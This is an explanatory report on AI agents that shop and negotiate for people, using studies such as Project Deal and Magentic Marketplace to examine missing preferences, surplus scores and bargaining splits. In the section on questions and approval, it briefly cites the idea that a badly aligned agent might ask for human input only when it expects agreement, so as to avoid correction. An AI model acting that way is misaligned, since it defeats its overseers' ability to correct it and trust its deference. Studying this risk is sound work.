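Ten books make 45 pairs. An agent that ranked the books at random would get about half the pairs right, which is 22 or 23, and the 61% result is 27 or 28. An agent would do equally well if it knew the person's preference for ten pairs and guessed the other 35 at random. Anthropic calls the result "surprisingly good" for such a short conversation. It may be, since the best possible score is probably below 100%, because a person who ranked the same books again a week later might put them in a different order.

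The percentage also doesn't measure how much each mistake matters. An agent that knew only a person's favourite book and guessed the order of the other nine would order 60% of pairs correctly on average, and so would an agent that knew only the person's least favourite. Knowing the favourite is far more useful in a market where each person takes home one book.

Missing information limited this market more than poor trading did, and more skilful trading couldn't have made up for it. Suppose two agents agree to swap books, each expecting its person to prefer the new one. If each is right 61% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, both people gain in only 37% of such swaps. One gains and the other loses in 48%, and both lose in 15%. More skilful haggling would help the agents complete more of these swaps, but it wouldn't make their predictions more accurate.

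Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did, so a user with a weaker model may not be able to compensate by telling it how to bargain. A better model might also learn more from the same chat, but it would still have to guess at whatever the user didn't mention. Books are a hard test because choosing them is mostly a matter of taste, whereas an agent buying a printer cable needs to know little more than which printer it is for.

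### The agent's own tastes

When Ben hasn't said which of two suitable laptops he would prefer, his agent still has to buy one. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) used a mock online shop to measure what influences AI models' choices in this situation. A product's position on the page strongly affected whether a model bought it, and the favoured positions differed between models. Changing the interface through which the models saw the shop didn't easily remove the effect.

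The models also preferred lower prices, higher ratings and more reviews, as most shoppers would, but the weight they gave to each varied widely. If Ben hasn't said whether half a star is worth an extra $20, the answer depends on which model his agent uses. It can also change when the developer upgrades the model, even if Ben's instructions and the products stay the same.

Page layout sways people too, so an agent with a position bias may only replace one error with another. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) reviews the research on such biases, including evidence that language models are more susceptible than people to nudges, which are changes in presentation that steer a choice without removing any options. A seller who learns what works on a popular model can use it on every customer whose agent runs on that model.

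Models may also buy too readily. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) had AI agents play customers using Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. In tasks where the agent was free to buy nothing, it put a product in the cart in 76 of 80 sessions. These agents were imitating customers rather than serving them, but Visa's test of shopping agents suggests the same tendency, since more than half of its failed runs ended in a purchase.

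The same experiment found that an agent and a human participant picked the same product in only 1.3% of cases. This is limited evidence of a difference between agents and people, because two people choosing from a huge catalogue would also seldom pick the same product. The simulated customers' opinions are stronger evidence, since they praised the assistant's efficiency and organisation almost uniformly, with less variety and nuance than the human participants. A developer who tests a shopping agent only on simulated customers is therefore likely to get reviews that are too favourable.

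Built-in tastes matter more when many agents share them. Reusens and colleagues describe early evidence that agents concentrate their purchases on a few products and choose more uniformly than people do. This can happen even if each agent guesses sensibly. Suppose 60 of 100 shoppers prefer a silver laptop and 40 prefer a black one, but none of them mentions colour. An agent that knows these proportions has the best chance of satisfying its own user by buying silver. If all 100 agents do this, 40 people get the wrong colour, and the maker of the black laptop sells nothing. Anyone relying on the sales figures would then conclude that nobody wants black. Because the mistakes all favour silver, they don't cancel out across the market as Hadfield and Koh's independent errors would.

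Developers can try to tailor an agent to its user by giving it a persona, a description of the user to act on. Reusens and colleagues report that personas help in simple tasks, but that models follow them inconsistently, may fall back on stereotypes, and have particular trouble with uncommon preferences. People with unusual tastes, whom agents already serve badly by default, therefore gain least from personas.

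### Interviews, questions and approval

A user can supply the missing information before the agent starts, while it works, or when it proposes a purchase. Each takes some effort. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in a chapter on AI agents in digital markets, describe people's demand for agents as a trade-off between the quality of the decision and the effort it saves them. A question that would settle the matter is worth asking if

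p × L > t,

where p is the chance that the agent would otherwise choose wrongly, L is what the wrong choice would cost the user, and t is the cost of the user's time and attention. Suppose the agent has a 39% chance of picking the wrong one of two laptops, and the mistake would cost Ben $100. A question is then worth up to $39. If the choice is between two paperbacks, and he values one just 50 cents more than the other, it is worth about 20 cents, which may not repay the interruption.

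No experiment seems to compare all three methods on the same purchases, but separate studies give some idea of their strengths. A longer interview is the closest equivalent to a longer contract. For Project Deal, Anthropic turned each participant's interview into written instructions for their agent. An interview interrupts the user only once and can inform many later purchases. But it takes place before anyone knows what will be on sale, so the user may spend much of it on preferences that never matter and not mention the one that does. Project Swap's agents reached 61% with five-minute interviews, and it would be useful to know how much ten or twenty minutes would add. Past choices may be easier to collect, since in Ellis and Huang's experiment two of them predicted as well as a written prompt.

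Questions during the task work more like planned renegotiation. Once the agent has found two laptops that differ only in their keyboards, it can limit its questions to keyboards. In Visa's test, the models that uncovered the most hidden requirements also passed most often. But an agent can ask only about gaps it has noticed. If it assumes everyone wants an English keyboard, it has no reason to ask Ben which layout he wants.

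Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that an advanced agent's willingness to seek human input could be evidence that its goals match the user's, because a badly aligned agent has more to lose from being corrected. But they point out that such an agent might learn to ask only when it expects agreement. The number of questions is therefore not a reliable sign of a good agent, and a designer would also need to look at what the agent asks about.

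Approval before purchase can catch mistakes that nobody thought to ask about, but only if the person can see them at the time. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, Project Deal's agents closed their deals without checking in with anyone. A quick look would have been enough to stop the agent that bought a participant a snowboard he already owned. Ben would spot an English keyboard in a photograph, but he wouldn't hear a noisy fan. In the bicycle example, Ana might approve each softer saddle without realising that it left less money for her brakes.

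Approval also becomes harder to do properly as agents do more. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that even non-technical employees at the company would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Many employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents. Office work produces far more text than shopping, but a household that delegates all its purchases could face the same problem on a smaller scale. If it approves everything without looking, the approval step still takes effort but gives little protection.

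A spending limit saves attention by requiring approval only above a certain price, but price is a poor guide to L, the harm a mistake would do. Mistakenly buying a $900 laptop that Ben can return for free may do less harm than buying a $15 medicine that interacts with one he already takes. An agent that based its requests for approval on likely harm would serve him better, but it would need information about his other medicine.

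## Economic surplus as a score for agents and markets

An agent that buys the wrong laptop may cost its user $5 or $300. A pass rate counts either mistake as one failure, while surplus measures the loss. Consumer surplus is the buyers' part of total surplus. Over all completed trades, it is Σ (v − p), where v is a buyer's willingness to pay and p is the price. Total surplus is Σ (v − c), where c is the seller's cost. The price drops out because the buyer pays it to the seller.

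Dollar totals are hard to compare between a market for laptops and a market for burritos, so researchers often report the total surplus that traders achieved as a share of the largest total that any set of trades could have produced. In the laptop example, the maximum is $200, from a sale to Ben. A sale to Ana produces $160 and scores 80%. To calculate the share, a researcher has to know what everybody would have paid or accepted, including the people who didn't trade.

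### What a rise in total surplus establishes

Suppose Ana gets the laptop for $240 under a marketplace's current rules, and a new rule would give it to Ben at the same price. Total surplus would rise from $160 to $200. Ben would gain $160 and Ana would lose $120. Ben could then pay Ana $130, which would leave him $30 and her $10 better off than under the current rules.

A change passes the Kaldor-Hicks test, named after the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, if the people who gain from it could compensate the people who lose and still be better off. The test doesn't require them to pay, so the change passes even if Ben keeps his $160 and Ana is left $120 worse off. A common defence is that most people gain from some changes and lose from others, so a policy of always raising total surplus leaves nearly everyone better off in the end. This defence is more plausible for shoppers with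 similar budgets than for Ana, who will keep losing to buyers with more money.

The result can also depend on who owns the laptop at the start. Ana would pay at most $360 for it, but once she owns it she might not sell it for less than $420. Ben would pay only $400, so moving the laptop from her to him fails the test. If Ben owned it and wanted at least $430, moving it to her would fail too. When a change affects several goods and their prices, both the change and its reversal can pass, which economists call the Scitovsky paradox.

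Simulations avoid these problems by giving each trader a fixed dollar value for each thing, whatever else the trader owns. A change then passes the test exactly when it raises total surplus. But such a simulation contains no information about how much an extra dollar matters to a rich or a poor household.

### A simulated market for burritos

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a market built at Microsoft in which AI agents acted for customers and businesses. A customer's agent searched for businesses, exchanged messages with their agents, received proposals and paid for one. The larger markets had 100 customers and 300 businesses, and the smaller ones had 33 customers and 99 businesses. The businesses were Mexican restaurants in one version and home-improvement contractors in another. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two amenities, such as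 outdoor seating.

The customer's utility from a transaction was

U = V × F − P,

where P is the price and F, for fit, is 1 if the transaction includes every required item and amenity and 0 otherwise. V is the value of having the whole request met, which Bansal and colleagues set at twice the average price of the items. Suppose a customer wants a burrito that costs $10 on average, at a restaurant with live music. V is then $20. A $9 burrito at a restaurant with live music gives a utility of $11. A $7 burrito at a restaurant without it gives −$7, because the meal counts as worthless. The main score, which Bansal and colleagues call consumer welfare, adds up these utilities and is a form of consumer surplus.

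They compared the agents with simple rules that had different amounts of information.

| Condition | Information | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Random by menu | Which businesses have the items | At random |
| Cheapest by menu | Items and prices | Lowest price |
| Random among suitable | Items and amenities | At random |
| Optimum | Items, amenities and prices | Cheapest suitable business |
| Agent with perfect search | The three best matches, plus whatever it learns by asking | Up to the agent |
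| Agent with ordinary search | Pages of ten results, plus whatever it learns by asking | Up to the agent |

With perfect search, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the optimum, so these models could evidently question businesses, compare their offers and pay when given good candidates. With ordinary search, the proprietary models as a group beat only the two rules that ignored amenities. An agent could match the remaining rule by always choosing a suitable restaurant, without looking at prices, so one that falls short of it is probably buying from unsuitable businesses or failing to buy at all. The total alone would have shown only that surplus was missing. The comparisons show that the problem was in finding and selecting businesses, since the same models did well with perfect search.

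### More results, worse choices

Bansal and colleagues then varied the number of search results from 3 to 100. Consumer welfare fell for every model they tested. It fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. The restaurants and their prices stayed the same, and an ideal buyer could have ignored the extra results, so the loss came from how the agents handled the list.

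An agent whose score falls only slightly can still do worse than one whose score falls further. In Microsoft's own summary, *Magentic Marketplace*, the optimum is about 2,200. GPT-4o fell from roughly 1,550 to 1,450, while GPT-4.1 fell from 1,850 to 1,700 but stayed well ahead. Sonnet 4 fell from 1,800 to 600, often because it contacted businesses that didn't sell what the customer wanted.

Most of the models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see. That can't fully explain the lower scores, because Gemini 2.5 Flash messaged every business and its score still fell. The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received. Bansal and colleagues suspect that this does more harm when lists are long, because an agent that starts many conversations is more likely to get a poor offer early. In a separate test, the agents accepted the first proposal 60 to 100% of the time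 and almost never accepted the third.

Bansal and colleagues describe this first-proposal bias as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for businesses that respond quickly, but it was smaller in some cases. GPT-4.1, for example, chose the first contractor 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time, a ratio of about 4.5. When the offers are equally good, the customer loses nothing by taking the first, so the acceptance rate doesn't measure lost surplus. The customer loses surplus when a better offer arrives too late. If that happens often, a restaurant may earn more by speeding up its software than by improving its food or cutting its prices.

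The models in this study date from 2025, and some newer ones handle long lists much better. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol at high reasoning effort in a simulated shop with 2,112 products on 88 pages. It bought the best product in 90% of runs. But when the shop promoted other products and buried the best one, the model stopped on the first page in all 50 runs and never found it. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) also reports that AI shoppers still strongly prefer whatever comes first.

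To fix the problem they had diagnosed, Li and colleagues gave the agent a tool to check, before paying, whether it had searched thoroughly enough and whether any missing fact could change its choice. They also had it write down the user's request at the start and keep to it. Together, these changes raised the success rate in the steered shop from zero to 80%. The rate was 66.7% with the checking tool alone, but only 13.3% with similar advice in the agent's instructions. The test had only three runs on each of five tasks, but its results fit the finding that the agents had stopped too early.

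Surplus would correct a weakness in their score, which counts a purchase as a success only if the product is the best in the shop. In the 50 failed runs, the agent bought a product that met all the user's stated requirements, but the success rate doesn't distinguish a slightly heavier laptop from a much worse one.

### The sellers' side of the account

Bansal and colleagues' score adds up only the customers' utilities. An agent that haggles a $9 burrito down to $6 raises it by $3, although total surplus stays the same. The score would rise further if the restaurant sold at a loss, because the formula leaves out the restaurant's costs. This is a defensible way to rate a shopping agent, which works for the buyer, but a poor way to choose rules for a whole marketplace.

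Zhu and Chang (2026), in *When Guardrails Look Effective*, show how badly it can mislead. They simulated the sale of hotel rooms with extras such as breakfast and late checkout, and tested two rules together. The hotel's agent couldn't ask about a guest's budget or alternatives, and it had to let guests decline the extras. Zhu and Chang wrote two simple programs to act as the hotel. One maximised profit, and the other forced guests to take extras that cost the hotel more than they were worth to the guests.

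| Hotel's program | Change for buyers | Change for hotel | Change in total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises profit | +44.0 | −68.5 | −24.5 |
| Forces wasteful extras | +44.0 | −25.3 | +18.7 |

Without the rules, the profit-maximising hotel took all of the guests' surplus, but it sold each guest exactly the extras that were worth more than they cost. Total surplus was already at its maximum, so the rules could only redistribute that surplus or reduce it. At the other hotel, the rules stopped money being wasted on unwanted extras. Judged only by the buyers' gains, the rules would seem to have worked equally well in both cases.

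Sellers also adapt to the agents they face. In *Accuracy Is Not Welfare*, Ning (2026) simulated two companies selling subscriptions with complicated fees. An AI buyer with a calculator picked the best offer 84% of the time, compared with 69% for a buyer that received the verified total cost of each offer. Across an evenly weighted range of possible offers, the calculator also produced more consumer surplus. Ning then looked for pricing patterns in which neither company could gain by changing its own pricing alone. In the worst of these for consumers, the buyer with the calculator kept 33 units of surplus, compared with 53 for the buyer with verified totals.

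A buyer that rarely makes mistakes can still make them at the prices most profitable for sellers. However, Ning's reversal is uncertain. When Ning recalculated the difference with resampled scenarios, it ranged from 13 units in the calculator's favour to 34 units against it. The safer conclusion is that neither accuracy nor surplus on a fixed set of offers predicts how much surplus consumers will keep once companies adjust their prices.

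### How much should agents know about each other?

Agents in the Microsoft market struggled mainly to find a restaurant that was a good match for the customer. Traders can also find a good match but fail to agree on terms. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun et al., 2026) separates these failures by measuring surplus at two points. It tests ten models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, mostly by having copies of the same model trade with each other. Each agent had instructions to maximise its own gain.

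In the resource trade, two agents with different stocks of two goods could exchange up to eight messages and agree on a swap. In the bargaining game, a buyer and a seller negotiated the price of one item. In the double auction, three buyers each submitted one bid and three sellers each submitted one asking price, all at the same time and with no chance to revise. The auction paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. Each pair traded at the midpoint of its two prices, and the auction stopped at the first pair whose bid was below the asking price.

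Erdogan and colleagues ran every market with three levels of disclosure.

| Disclosure | Resource trade | Bargaining | Double auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least | Own values | Own value or cost | Own value or cost |
| Coarse | Also which good the other agent prefers | Also that a profitable price exists | Also the ranking of buyers by value and of sellers by cost |
| Full | Also the other agent's exact values | Also the other side's exact value or cost | Also everyone's exact values and costs |

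They then calculated three numbers. Realised performance, W, is the score of the final outcome as a share of the best possible score. Candidate quality, Q, is the score of the best opportunity that the agents identified. In the resource trade, this is the best swap that anyone proposed and that would have left neither agent worse off. In the auction, it is what the pairs formed by the submitted prices would have gained if every profitable pair had traded. The gap

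L = Q − W

is the part that the agents identified but didn't realise. A low Q means that they failed to find good trades, and a large L means that they found them and then lost them.

For the resource trade and the auction, the score is total surplus. The results below give W, the share of possible gains that the agents realised.

| Market | Model | Coarse disclosure | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
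| Resource trade | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Resource trade | GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Resource trade | GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |
| Resource trade | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| Double auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Double auction | Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Double auction | GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Double auction | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

In the resource trade, the models in the table that were already realising close to the maximum gains did worse with exact values, while those that had been missing about 30% of the gains did better. In the auction, full disclosure lowered realised gains for nine of the ten models.

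Bargaining needs a different score, because any agreed price produces the same total surplus. Erdogan and colleagues used one that is highest when the two sides split the gains equally and zero when they don't agree. The two scores can move in opposite directions. With six messages, full disclosure raised Grok 4.7's agreement rate from 80% to 100%, which maximized total surplus, but their score fell from 0.71 to 0.17 because the agreements had become very lopsided.

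### Why exact values help and hurt

In one of the value patterns from the resource trade, more information can reduce the agents' combined gain. With apples and pears as the goods, one agent has three apples and one pear, and values each apple at 45 and each pear at 55. The other has one apple and three pears, and values each apple at 95 and each pear at 5. If they swap three apples for three pears, the first agent gains 30 and the second gains 270, for a total of 300, the most they can achieve.

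The apple owner would rather give one apple for three pears. That swap is worth 120 to the apple owner and 80 to the pear owner. Both benefit, but the total is only 200. If the pear owner had already proposed the even swap and the two settled on the three-pear swap instead, Q would be 100%, W would be 67% and L would be 33 percentage points.

Under coarse disclosure, the apple owner knows only that the pear owner prefers apples. If that preference were mild, say 55 for an apple and 45 for a pear, the pear owner would lose 80 by giving three pears for one apple and would refuse. An even swap is safer because it benefits both agents however strong their preferences are. With exact values, the apple owner can see that the pear owner would gain from the three-for-one trade, which makes it tempting to propose.

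The agents' behaviour partly matches this account. In markets where the second agent to speak had more to gain from such offers, GPT-6 Sol's agents made 1.50 of them per negotiation under full disclosure, up from 0.63. As a share of the maximum, the second agent's gain rose by 11.1 percentage points and the other agent's fell by 22.5. GPT-6 Luna's agents also made more of these offers, but their total gains rose. A weaker trader may gain more from finding better swaps than it loses from harder bargaining.

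The auction leaves even less room to recover from an aggressive demand. Suppose a buyer values an item at 90 and a seller can supply it for 40. If neither knows the other's figure, the buyer might bid 80 and the seller might ask for 50, and they trade at 65. If both know both figures, the seller may ask for 80 because the buyer could afford it, while the buyer bids 50 because the seller could accept it. They don't trade, and together they lose a gain of 50. Any price between 40 and 90 would have benefited both, but they had no chance to settle on one.

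Q and W show that this is roughly what happened to Claude Opus 5.5. Its candidate quality stayed above 99% under both kinds of disclosure, so the submitted prices still matched the right buyers and sellers. The fall to 64.1% came from pairs in which the buyer bid less than the seller asked. With full disclosure, sellers set prices further above their costs in every model, and buyers bid further below their values in every model except Gemini 3.7 Flash. The loss was greatest where the last profitable trade had a wide margin, which gave both sides the most to bargain over.

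Erdogan and colleagues ran each model at low reasoning effort, and their error estimates don't cover how much a model's answers vary when it is given the same market twice. But chance is unlikely to explain the auction results, because so many of the models moved in the same direction. The effect also persisted when they mixed models. They paired four of the models in all six combinations, and every pair did worse in the auction under full disclosure, by 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points.

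Auctions with human traders suggest that having only one round is an important part of the problem. Vernon Smith ran four early experiments in which traders knew everyone's values and costs, and one side would get nearly all the gains at the competitive price. Prices no longer settled there reliably, and Smith thought the disadvantaged sellers were holding out for more. Kimbrough and Smyth (2018), in *Testing the Boundaries of the Double Auction*, repeated the test with four buyers and four sellers who could keep making offers over repeated trading periods. Prices converged fairly well despite complete information. They failed to converge when individual traders could move the price by holding back goods, whether or not the traders had complete information. AI agents might also recover from excessive demands if they could try again, but the main auction experiment gave them only one round.

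### Finding trades when there are more goods

With two goods, a ranking is usually enough to find a good swap. Erdogan and colleagues also ran markets with ten goods, where the agents had far more combinations to consider and some exchanges reduced the total. There, giving agents exact values instead of rankings raised candidate quality for all ten models and increased realised gains for nine. GPT-5.1 went from 63.8% of the maximum with rankings to 80.4% with exact values. Agents could still use the extra information to bargain hard, but finding a good trade had become the larger problem.

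Conversation can replace some of this disclosure. When Erdogan and colleagues extended negotiations over two goods from two messages to twelve, GPT-5.1's realised gains rose by 30.6 percentage points if the agents initially knew only their own values, but by 2.8 points if they started with full information.

Another option is to give the exact values to a third party that isn't trying to profit from them. In 30 of the two-good markets, Erdogan and colleagues added a third copy of the same model as a mediator, instructed to maximise total gains. The mediator proposed one swap, and each trader privately accepted or rejected it. With exact values, the mediator came close to the maximum total gains. With only rankings, or no information about values, it did worse than direct negotiation, because it had to guess while the traders could learn from each other's messages.

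For the four models tested, disclosing exact values worked best with a mediator, while disclosing rankings worked better in direct negotiation. The experiment doesn't show that moving the information to the mediator was enough to improve the results, because the mediator also had a different goal and the traders could no longer make counteroffers. It also assumes that the mediator knows the traders' true values. Traders who had to report their own values would have a reason to exaggerate.

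### What a surplus score measures

A high share of the maximum surplus may reflect the market's rules more than the agents' skill. Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced human traders in a double auction with programs that made random offers but could not buy above their value or sell below their cost. The programs realised close to 100% of the possible gains. A developer who reports that an AI agent achieves 95% in such a market should also report what random offers achieve there, just as Bansal and colleagues compared their agents with simple rules.

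The score also depends on which costs the researcher counts. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), AI buyers and sellers in a supply chain realised about 95% of the possible surplus. They took about three rounds to agree, and the figure fell to about 66% when the calculation included the cost of delay. The lower figure is the better guide if the goods lose value during negotiation, while the higher one is better if rounds take a few seconds and nothing is urgent.

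Researchers can calculate surplus correctly and still credit a gain to the wrong cause. In an early version of their hotel study, with AI models playing both sides, Zhu and Chang found that their two rules raised total surplus by 87.4, 35.0 and 28.8 units for three sizes of model. But the agents under the rules had also used a different form for making offers and a different procedure for choosing among them. When Zhu and Chang gave all the agents the same form and procedure, the effects became +7.2, −13.9 and +23.8, and only the negative one was clearly different from zero. The differences in form and procedure had produced most of the apparent benefit for the smallest model.

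With suitable comparisons, surplus is a good tool for finding waste. It can distinguish a failure to find a trade from a failure to agree on one, which need different fixes. But this requires knowing the traders' true values. If an item is worth 90 to the buyer and costs the seller 40, a failed trade wastes a gain of 50. An outsider who saw only the buyer's bid of 50 and the seller's asking price of 80 would conclude that no deal was possible.

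## Who gets the gains

Total surplus is $200 whenever Ben buys the laptop, at any price from $200 to $400, so it gives no information about bargaining power, which is the ability to pull the price towards one's own end of that range. A researcher who cares about bargaining power has to report the split as well. Ben's share of the gains is

(400 − p) / 200,

which is 95% at $210 and 5% at $390.

The total stays fixed here only because Ben buys at every price in the range. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) simulates one market like this, where a higher price just moves money from consumers to firms, and another where customers can respond to high prices by not buying. In the second, one group of AI sellers priced so high that the surplus was 12.9% lower than it would have been under ordinary competition.

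Some common scores for negotiating agents also leave out how the gains are split. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tests agents that negotiate for a person, and it counts an agent as loyal if it never commits the person to terms worse than their limit. An agent that pays $399 for Ben's laptop passes, and only the benchmark's separate surplus figure distinguishes it from one that pays $210. Counting agreements is even cruder, because the count includes deals that are worse than the person's limit. Stanford HAI's article *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes an AI buyer whose user hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that usually cost $1,000. The agent bought it for $900. If $500 was the most the user would pay, the agreement left them $400 worse off than with no deal.

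### One market, run four times

Project Deal, which Anthropic ran in December 2025 and published in April 2026, measured how the split of gains changes when people have agents of different quality. The participants were 69 employees in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Each had $100 to spend and afterwards received a gift card for that amount, plus what they had earned and minus what they had spent.

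Anthropic ran four copies of the market at the same time, with the same people, belongings and instructions. In two copies, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. Participants didn't know what distinguished the copies, and learned only at the end which one was real. The real market was one of the two all-Opus copies, and its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

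Many items sold in more than one copy of the market, so Anthropic could compare the prices different models got for the same item. For example, the same person bought the same broken folding bike for $38 when Haiku was selling it and $65 when Opus was.

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
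| Price received for the same item | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal (scale of 1 to 7) | +0.22 | 0.378 |

Each price effect is about an eighth of the average price of $20.05. The effects may overstate Opus's skill at haggling, because Anthropic randomly assigned the models but not the deals, and Opus agents may have found better opportunities.

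The two price effects almost cancel if both sides have Opus. Compared with a sale between two Haiku agents, an Opus seller raises the price by $2.68 and an Opus buyer lowers it by $2.45. If the effects add up, two Opus agents trade at a price 23 cents higher than two Haiku agents. Each user has a reason to pay for the better model, but if everyone does so, nobody gains much on price. The additional deals could benefit everyone, although some probably came at the expense of people with Haiku, since only one agent can buy a given item.

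### What the participants noticed

Anthropic then showed participants their results from all four markets and asked them to rate the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 meaning that it favoured neither. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Participants also ranked their four sets of purchases and sales. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 their Haiku results.

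Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. The rankings are weak evidence for this. A split of 17 to 11 could easily be chance (p = 0.345), but with only 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant, so the test could have missed a moderate preference. People were also ranking everything they had bought and sold, not just the prices. Someone who made an average number of trades, just under three sales and three purchases, would lose about $14 on prices by having Haiku, and might reasonably care more about whether they got a bike at all.

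The fairness ratings are more informative because they concern individual deals, although an average near 4 can come from deals that were all fair or from an even mix of deals that favoured each side. People gave Haiku's deals the same average rating as Opus's, even though Haiku got worse prices. This is probably because people judge a deal by whether the price seems reasonable, and many different prices can seem reasonable. Ben might be happy to get his laptop for $390 if he doesn't know that another agent would have paid $210.

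A satisfaction survey can therefore miss a loss that shows up in prices. Finding the loss requires a comparison price, and an ordinary shopper sees only one version of each purchase. A developer could get comparison prices by re-running a sample of negotiations with a different model, as Anthropic did. But a deal that never happened has no price, so price comparisons don't measure what people with Haiku lost by making two fewer deals.

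These results may not hold in other settings. The participants were colleagues who had volunteered to let AI trade for them, and half of the items sold for $12 or less. One participant asked his agent to be nice because he didn't want his co-workers to see him as a haggler. Companies trading for profit would have less reason to bargain gently, which could widen the price gaps, but they would also have more reason to check their agents' results.

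### Models, instructions and the people who write them

Some participants in Project Deal told their agents to bargain aggressively, but this had no clear benefit. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less. Aggressive sellers' items sold for about $6 more, but these sellers had also asked for about $26 more to begin with, and the difference in sale price was no longer significant once Anthropic accounted for that.

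Other studies suggest that instructions can matter a lot. Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) kept the model fixed and varied the people who wrote its instructions. According to *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the agents' results reflected and amplified the differences between those people. If so, giving everyone the same model wouldn't give everyone the same bargaining power. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) describe a competition in which people designed and refined prompts for negotiating agents. The agents then held more than 180,000 negotiations with each other, and warmer agents achieved better outcomes (MIT Sloan, *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*).

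These findings may be compatible with Anthropic's. Asking a model to be aggressive adds little to what it already does, whereas a competitor who refines a prompt over many attempts can give the model a whole strategy. The competition also suggests that aggression may be the wrong thing to ask for.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* adds evidence on how the choice of model affects the split. In 9,840 simulated negotiations, an AI buyer and an AI seller agreed on a quantity of goods and a payment, and only the buyer knew how strong demand was. When copies of the same model played both roles, the buyer's average share of the surplus was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's Qwen models. A difference in ability can't explain why Qwen's buyers did much better than its sellers, since both used the same model.

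Among models from the same company, the stronger one did somewhat better. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer kept 37.9% of the surplus and the smaller GPT-5-mini kept 35.2%. Across companies, general ability was a poor predictor of a model's share. Qwen's most capable model kept only 27% when it sold to other companies' models, the worst result of any top model in that role. In December 2026, Yale publicised an analysis of which of five leading models does best in 15,000 simulated negotiations (Newsroom America, *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks*, 2026). The supply-chain results suggest that any such ranking may change with the model's role and opponent.

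In the supply-chain experiment, the agents' instructions specified how patient each side was, meaning how much value it would lose if agreement was delayed. Both agents knew both settings. These settings accounted for 90% of the variation in the split that the experiment's design produced, partly because the experimenters varied patience more widely than the other factors. A firm could therefore gain by telling its agent to act more patiently than the firm really is, although the best setting depended on the model and the role.

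The least capable models also accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and none for the top tier. An automatic profit check before signing would catch these contracts, but not a contract that left a firm with 5% of the gains.

In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), where AI agents run an online business for a simulated year, nearly every concluded negotiation ended in agreement, so the agreement rate couldn't separate good negotiators from bad ones, but the split of the bargaining range could. When buying from suppliers, Claude Opus 4.7 kept 81% of the range and Kimi K2.6 kept 60%. In Ben's case, those shares would mean paying about $238 and $281, respectively. The choice of model made about four times as much difference as the supplier's bargaining style.

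Sellers with weaker agents face similar losses. Stanford HAI reports that they earned up to 14% less profit than sellers in negotiations between equally capable agents. People who bargain for themselves may also fall behind. *PieArena* (2026), which draws on 167 negotiation sessions between people at an elite business school, concludes that leading models now negotiate at the level of MBA students.

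### A different price for each buyer

With personalised pricing, a seller with enough data can offer each buyer a price close to the most that buyer would pay, without haggling. *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (Dubé and Misra, 2023) tested this at ZipRecruiter, a recruitment website whose customers are businesses.

Dubé and Misra first quoted ZipRecruiter's new customers randomly chosen monthly prices and recorded who subscribed. From this they estimated how each customer's likelihood of subscribing depended on the price and on details given at registration, such as the customer's location and the jobs it was advertising. They estimated that the most profitable single price was $327, far above the $99 that ZipRecruiter was charging. The most profitable personalised prices ranged from $126 to $6,292, with a median of $277. ZipRecruiter's managers were unwilling to go above $499,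 so Dubé and Misra also calculated the results with that cap.

| Pricing | Revenue per potential customer | Consumer surplus per potential customer | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $327 for everyone | $39.01 | $95.22 | $134.23 |
| Personalised | $46.57 | $71.41 | $117.98 |
| Personalised, capped at $499 | $42.21 | $93.28 | $135.49 |

Dubé and Misra treat revenue as profit. Personalised pricing without the cap raised profit by 19% over the best single price, $327, but lowered consumer surplus by 25% (23% in their 2017 working paper). Even so, 63% of customers were offered a price below $327.

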